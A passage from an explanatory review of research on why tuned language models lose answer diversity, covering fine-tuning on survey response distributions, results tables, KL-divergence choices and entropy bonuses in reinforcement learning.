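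The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Pretraining makes some answers more available than others, and tuning then increases the share of a few of them, which may not be the ones the base model gave most often. The balance probably varies by subject. Pretraining makes a very old metaphor, such as time as a river, a strong candidate, while the evidence points more to supervised fine-tuning as the reason models choose Japan over every other country. This is compatible with the finding that base models are better at playing varied members of a group, since those tests used prompts that encouraged them to write as different people.

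### Training a model to keep disagreement

If the training target is the problem, one remedy is to train the model to match the distribution of human answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Each training example names a group, such as people living in the South, and gives the share of that group that chose each answer. Training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to a common answer.

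The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from 22 groups' answers to questions on topics outside the training data:

| Model | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

An even spread over the answer options scores a distance of 0.178, and two samples of real people are 0.031 apart. Fine-tuning reduced the models' distance by 32 to 40%, and by 34 to 42% on questions from a different American survey. It also made model size matter less. The gap between the best and worst models in the table fell from 0.035 to 0.012, and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama did better than the untuned 70-billion-parameter one.

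All of these groups were American, but Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tested the approach internationally in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on part of the World Values Survey and tested them on new questions, new populations and both at once. Their method first trains the model to match the distribution of answers for each background, then to learn how answers typically shift when one characteristic changes, such as whether someone lives in a city or the countryside. The second step helps because a small group's answers are a noisy guide to its real opinions.

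Averaged over the three tests, the distance from the real answers was:

| Model | Untuned | Distributions matched | Shifts learned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.106 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.098 | 0.067 | 0.061 |

Both steps helped at both sizes, and training reduced the distance much more than the eightfold increase in parameters did. On new populations, the larger model was worse before training (0.105 compared with 0.095) but better afterward (0.062 compared with 0.067). Huang, Li and Shao conclude that greater size helps mainly when combined with this kind of training. But their results before training are mixed, because the larger model was clearly better even then when both the questions and the populations were new.

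As written in the paper, the loss is the mode-seeking reverse KL divergence. Training with it still brought the models closer to the answers of divided populations, because the target was a real distribution of answers. This supports the idea that the target matters more than the direction of the divergence, although neither survey study compared the two directions on the same data.

When a model played individuals in Ziaei's test, survey training made its predictions more accurate but narrowed the spread of its answers further. The two studies of answer distributions measured the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice options, so they don't show whether the same models would write more varied stories or advice. Centaur's training on human choices likewise helped mainly on questions that divide people.

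Sorensen and colleagues take a broader approach in *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, including human preferences and random draws, to teach them to match whatever distribution the examples in a prompt suggest. They report that the resulting models often cover the range of valid answers and match the target distribution better than both base models and ordinary assistants.

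Changing the reward is another option. Karouzos and colleagues point to proposals to build variety into preference optimization or limit how much reinforcement learning reduces entropy, and they suspect such changes are necessary to raise the final level of variety. Their closest evidence is from the RL-Zero models, which kept 99% of the base model's variety when training rewarded following instructions and 88% when it rewarded working code. This may be because a narrower range of answers can pass a code test.

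A simple version of such a method adds a bonus for entropy, with weight α. The optimum is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(y)/(α+β))

In the yes/no example, with β at 0.1, a bonus weight of 0.3 reduces the share of "yes" answers from 99% to 75%. But the bonus rewards an even spread of answers regardless of what people think. If the raters had no preference between the answers, ordinary training would leave the model at 60/40, and the bonus would move it to about 53/47. The bonus would also weaken a strong consensus. Rewarding variety can therefore prevent a collapse, but matching a particular country's opinions still requires data from people who live there.
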